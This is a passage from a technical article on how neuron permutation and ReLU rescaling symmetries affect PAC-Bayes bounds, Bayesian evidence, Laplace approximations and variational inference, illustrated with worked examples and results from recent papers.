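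For the best β, the last two terms add up to $\sqrt{(\mathrm{KL} + \ln(1/\delta))/2M}$, so dividing the divergence by four roughly halves the bound if the training error is small. A bound above 1 is vacuous, because no error rate exceeds 1.

The Bayesian evidence Z is the average likelihood of the training data over the prior. With L as the total negative log-likelihood,

$$Z = \int \rho(\theta)\, e^{-L(\theta)}\, d\theta, \qquad \ln Z \ge -\mathbb{E}_Q[L] - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

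The inequality holds for every Q and becomes an equality when Q is the exact posterior. So −ln Z is the shortest total description length, in nats, that any Q can achieve.

### The order of neurons and the n! factor

Suppose a sender transmits the n neurons of a hidden layer one at a time to a receiver who doesn't need to know their order. With two different neurons, A and B, the sender can transmit AB or BA. If both sides agree beforehand that AB means 0 and BA means 1, the order carries an extra bit without lengthening the message. With n different neurons, the order can carry $\log_2(n!)$ bits, and a code that doesn't use the order wastes them.

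For 512 neurons this is about 3,875 bits, or 7.6 per neuron. If each neuron has 784 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, the waste is about a hundredth of a bit per weight.

The same factor appears in the evidence. Integrating over one mode of the posterior and ignoring its copies underestimates the evidence. David MacKay and Christopher Bishop therefore multiplied the evidence of one mode of a tanh network by $n!\,2^n$, where $n!$ counts the orderings of the $n$ neurons and $2^n$ counts their sign flips. With 512 neurons, this adds 2,686 nats to the log evidence for the orderings and 355 for the flips. As with volumes, the correction usually matters only when comparing networks of different widths.

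Multiplying by n! overcounts if the copies overlap. Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024) derived the exact correction in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*. Averaging a distribution Q around one solution over all orderings of the neurons doesn't change which functions the sampled networks compute, or with what probabilities. If the prior treats all orderings alike, averaging lowers the divergence from the prior by the mutual information between the ordering and the weights, which is how much one can learn about the ordering from a weight vector drawn from the average. This amount lies between zero and the log of the number of copies, and reaches the maximum only if the copies are completely separate, as Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*.

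The overcount can be large when some neurons are unused. Suppose 256 of the 512 neurons are unused and Q gives all of them the same distribution. Swapping two unused neurons then leaves Q unchanged, so the right factor is 512!/256! and the saving is about 2,190 bits instead of 3,875. No factor is needed if the measured region is connected and already contains all the orderings.

### Rescaling and PAC-Bayes bounds

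Rescaling can change a PAC-Bayes bound by any amount. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, begin with a single ReLU neuron. (They use the bound above, but print β² in its second term where the standard proof gives β.) Their prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with standard deviation s. Q is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with each standard deviation equal to the size of the weight itself. In the one-neuron example this gives

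$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \frac{w^2 + v^2}{s^2} - 1 - \ln\frac{vw}{s^2}.$$

With s = 1, the divergence is 1 nat at (1, 1) and 99 nats at (10, 0.1), and it grows without limit further along the hyperbola, even though the distribution over functions is the same at every point. The divergence is smallest at the balanced point, where it is 1 nat for u = 1 and 2.3 nats for u = 2.

The bound holds for every Q at once, and rescaling Q changes neither the training error nor the test error. One may therefore use whichever rescaling makes the divergence smallest, even though this choice depends on the training data. For a neuron with k incoming and m outgoing weights, rescaling by a factor a gives

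$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{a^2 S_{\text{in}} + S_{\text{out}}/a^2}{2s^2} - (k - m)\ln a + \text{constant},$$

where $S_{\text{in}}$ and $S_{\text{out}}$ are the average sums of squares of the incoming and outgoing weights under Q. The first term is a penalty on the norm. The second comes from the factor $a^{k-m}$ by which rescaling changes volume. At the minimum,

$$a^2 S_{\text{in}} - \frac{S_{\text{out}}}{a^2} = (k - m)\,s^2.$$

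Kobialka and colleagues' equation for adjacent layers in the exact posterior has the same form.

In a deeper network, the volume term is linear in the logarithms of the neurons' factors, and the norm term is convex in them, as in Laurent and colleagues' proof about least-norm weights. Rouchouse and colleagues prove that the sum of the two terms has exactly one minimum. Their algorithm finds it by adjusting one neuron at a time, with an exact formula for each step. Neurons in the same layer don't affect one another's formulas, so the algorithm can adjust all the odd layers together and then all the even ones.

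They tested this on fully connected networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million parameters, trained on 55,000 handwritten digits, and on a convolutional network with 5.2 million parameters, trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Rescaling typically reduced the divergence to a quarter of its original value and halved the bound, and some vacuous bounds fell below 1. The bounds were still far above the measured test error, which was only 2 to 4 per cent for the digit networks.

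Part of the gain may come from correcting a poorly chosen prior. For the digit networks, the standard deviation was 1 for the prior and 0.03 for Q. A neuron with 784 incoming weights of size 0.05 and 10 outgoing weights of size 0.3 would then have a divergence of about 2,390 nats. The best rescaling, by a factor of 17, would reduce this to about 580 nats, which is also a factor of four. But a prior with a standard deviation of 0.06 would give about 650 nats without any rescaling. This objection is weaker for the CIFAR-10 network, where Rouchouse and colleagues drew the prior's standard deviation at random between 0.01 and 1.

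Averaging Q over the orderings of the neurons is also allowed, but it would help much less, reducing the divergence by at most 2,686 nats for a layer of 512 neurons. With 55,000 examples, the bound is below 1 only if the divergence is below about 110,000 nats, even if the training error is zero.

### Why the fully invariant bound is hard to compute

Optimizing over rescalings still leaves a divergence between distributions over weights. Rouchouse and colleagues show that the bound remains valid if one first maps each weight vector to its path products and the signs of its weights, which rescaling doesn't change. One then measures the divergence between the images of Q and P under this map. By the data processing inequality, applying the same map to two distributions can't increase the divergence between them. This gives the chain

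$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{paths and signs}} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}_{\text{best random rescaling}} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}_{\text{best fixed rescaling}} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

A fixed rescaling applies the same factors to every weight vector, while a random rescaling can use different factors for different weight vectors, so fixed rescalings are a special case of random ones. Any of the four terms gives a valid bound.

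Only the two terms on the right are practical to compute. A product of independent Gaussian weights isn't Gaussian. For two weights its density is a Bessel-type function, as in the one-neuron example, and even then the divergence rarely has a closed form. Different paths also share weights, so their products are dependent and the divergence doesn't split into a sum of one-dimensional terms. Finding the best random rescaling means searching over all the ways the factors could depend on the weights. Rouchouse and colleagues leave open whether that search would reach the path-and-sign term.

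### Exact evidence and the Laplace approximation

Under a fixed prior, the exact evidence for a given architecture and dataset is an integral over the whole weight space. It doesn't depend on the trained weights, so rescaling or reordering them can't change it. The inconsistency comes from estimating the integral at one point.

The Laplace approximation does this by fitting a Gaussian to the posterior at the trained weight vector θ. Write τ = 1/s² for the prior precision and C for the curvature matrix of the total loss. Then

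$$\ln Z \approx -L(\theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det\!\left(I + C/\tau\right) - \tfrac{\tau}{2}\|\theta\|^2.$$

In empirical Bayes, one chooses τ by maximizing this expression, which sets the prior's scale from the training data alone. Pal and Rai (2026) show in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* that the result depends on where the trained weights lie on their orbit. Rescaling changes C and the norm of θ but not the prior's precision matrix τI, so the changes don't cancel.

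They work out the one-neuron case exactly. Let q = w² + v², and let κ be the sum of x² over the examples divided by the variance of the noise in the outputs. The chosen precision is

$$\tau^* = \frac{-\kappa q + \sqrt{\kappa^2 q^2 + 4\kappa}}{2},$$

which is close to 1/q when κ is large. The Bessel formula for prior mass gives the exact evidence for comparison. For u = 1 and large κ:

| Method | Chosen τ | Evidence relative to exact |
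|---|---|---|
| Exact integral | 0.60 | 1 |
| Laplace at (1, 1) | 0.50 | 1.63 |
| Laplace at (10, 0.1) | 0.010 | 0.033 |

At the balanced point the approximation is fairly good. At (10, 0.1) it gives a prior standard deviation of 10 instead of 1.3, and evidence about 30 times too small. When data are scarce, the predicted uncertainty also differs between the two points. With κ = 1, the variance of the slope is 0.83 at (1, 1) and 1.00 at (10, 0.1).

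Strictly, the Laplace approximation applies only at a peak of the posterior, where the weights are balanced. But none of the networks Laurent and colleagues examined had reached the least-norm point of its orbit.

### A canonical form for the evidence

Pal and Rai's repair is to move the trained weights to a standard point on the orbit before applying the approximation. If p is the length of a neuron's incoming weights, bias included, and r is the length of its outgoing weights, they rescale the network until every neuron satisfies

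$$p^{\,1-\gamma} = r^{\,\gamma}$$

for a chosen γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0 the incoming weights have length 1, with γ = 1 the outgoing weights do, and γ = ½ gives the balanced, least-norm weights. They find this point by adjusting the neurons repeatedly. They have no general proof that the procedure converges, but it did so in all their experiments.

For any fixed γ, the evidence, the chosen τ and the predicted uncertainty are now the same for all rescaled copies of a network, but they still depend on γ. In the one-neuron example with large κ, and with τ chosen separately for each slope, the exact evidence is twice as large for data with slope 1 as for data with slope 2. The approximation gives the same ratio at γ = ½, but gives 2.5 at both γ = 0 and γ = 1. Pal and Rai treat γ as part of the prior and choose the value with the highest approximate evidence. With a single Gaussian prior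 on the weights instead, only γ = ½ puts the approximation at the peak, and higher approximate evidence at another γ is no reason to prefer that γ.

In their main test, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons on Fashion-MNIST and made 20 rescaled copies with the same outputs. They drew the log of each neuron's rescaling factor from a standard Gaussian. Across the copies, the chosen τ varied by a factor of 4.1, the log evidence by 34,700 nats, and the probability of a class for the same image by up to 0.26. The canonical form removed this variation, except for rounding error.

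These random rescalings change ln τ and the squared norm much more than retraining the network from scratch does. Across Pal and Rai's retrained networks, the standard deviation of ln τ was 0.016, compared with 0.356 under rescaling, and that of the squared norm was 4.7, compared with 1,016. Networks trained by the same method therefore seem to end at similar places on their orbits, as Zhang and colleagues' experiments on flatness also suggested.

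A shared position on the orbit can still give poorly calibrated predictions. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, without any artificial rescaling, the standard approximation gave an average confidence of 53 per cent and an accuracy of 77 per cent. Moving to the canonical form raised the confidence to 64 per cent and cut the calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.248 to 0.130, while accuracy stayed about the same. In three ResNets, where Pal and Rai applied the approximation only to the last layer, the trained weights were already nearly balanced and predictions hardly changed.

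Rescaling can also reverse a choice between models. On CIFAR-10, the canonical evidence was 12,400 nats higher for a network of width 64 than for one of width 128. When Pal and Rai rescaled the narrower network strongly and the wider one mildly, the standard evidence was higher for the wider network in all 400 comparisons. When they rescaled both equally strongly, the order almost never changed. The method doesn't apply directly to networks with normalization layers, which have different symmetries.

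### Approximations that settle between copies

Variational inference approximates the posterior with a distribution from a simple family, chosen to maximize the lower bound on ln Z given earlier. The usual mean-field family gives each weight an independent Gaussian. Such a distribution can't cover all the permuted copies of a solution, and one might expect it to settle on a single copy, which would be enough for making predictions.

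This doesn't always happen. Gelberg and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 1. When the two means were less than about 5 apart, the fit ended halfway between them, even though it had started on one of them. As in the earlier tanh example, the midpoint between two copies of a network can fit the data badly. If a network outputs max(w₁x, 0) + max(w₂x, 0) and the data come from α|x|, the two solutions are (α, −α) and (−α, α). Their midpoint is (0, 0), where the output is always zero.

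They also proved that as a network with one hidden layer gets wider, the distance from a solution to its nearest permuted copy becomes small relative to the norm of the weights. Settling between copies should therefore become more of a problem. To prevent it, they average the distribution over all orderings of the hidden neurons and train with the bound for that average, which they estimate from a small random sample of orderings. The gain in accuracy on handwritten digits was small but grew with width, from about 0.03 percentage points with 5 hidden neurons to 0.12 points with 30.

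The permutation correction also depends on Q. Kurle and colleagues point out that it vanishes when Q equals the prior, because all the copies of Q then coincide. Maximizing the uncorrected bound therefore favours distributions closer to the prior, which contain less information from the data.

Kurle and colleagues demonstrate the effect for a continuous symmetry in a linear model that predicts the average of K weights. The data constrain the average and leave the other K − 1 directions free. A mean-field approximation, which gives each weight an independent Gaussian, can make the average precise only by making every weight precise, and the penalty for this grows with K. In one example, the average has a prior variance of 1, and ten observations reduce it to 0.006 in the exact posterior. Their formulas give 0.055 under the best mean-field approximation for K = 10 and 0.85 for K = 1,000, so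 with many weights the data barely affect the approximation. Including the symmetry in the bound recovers the exact posterior in this model, but Kurle and colleagues have no efficient way to compute the correction for networks with several layers.
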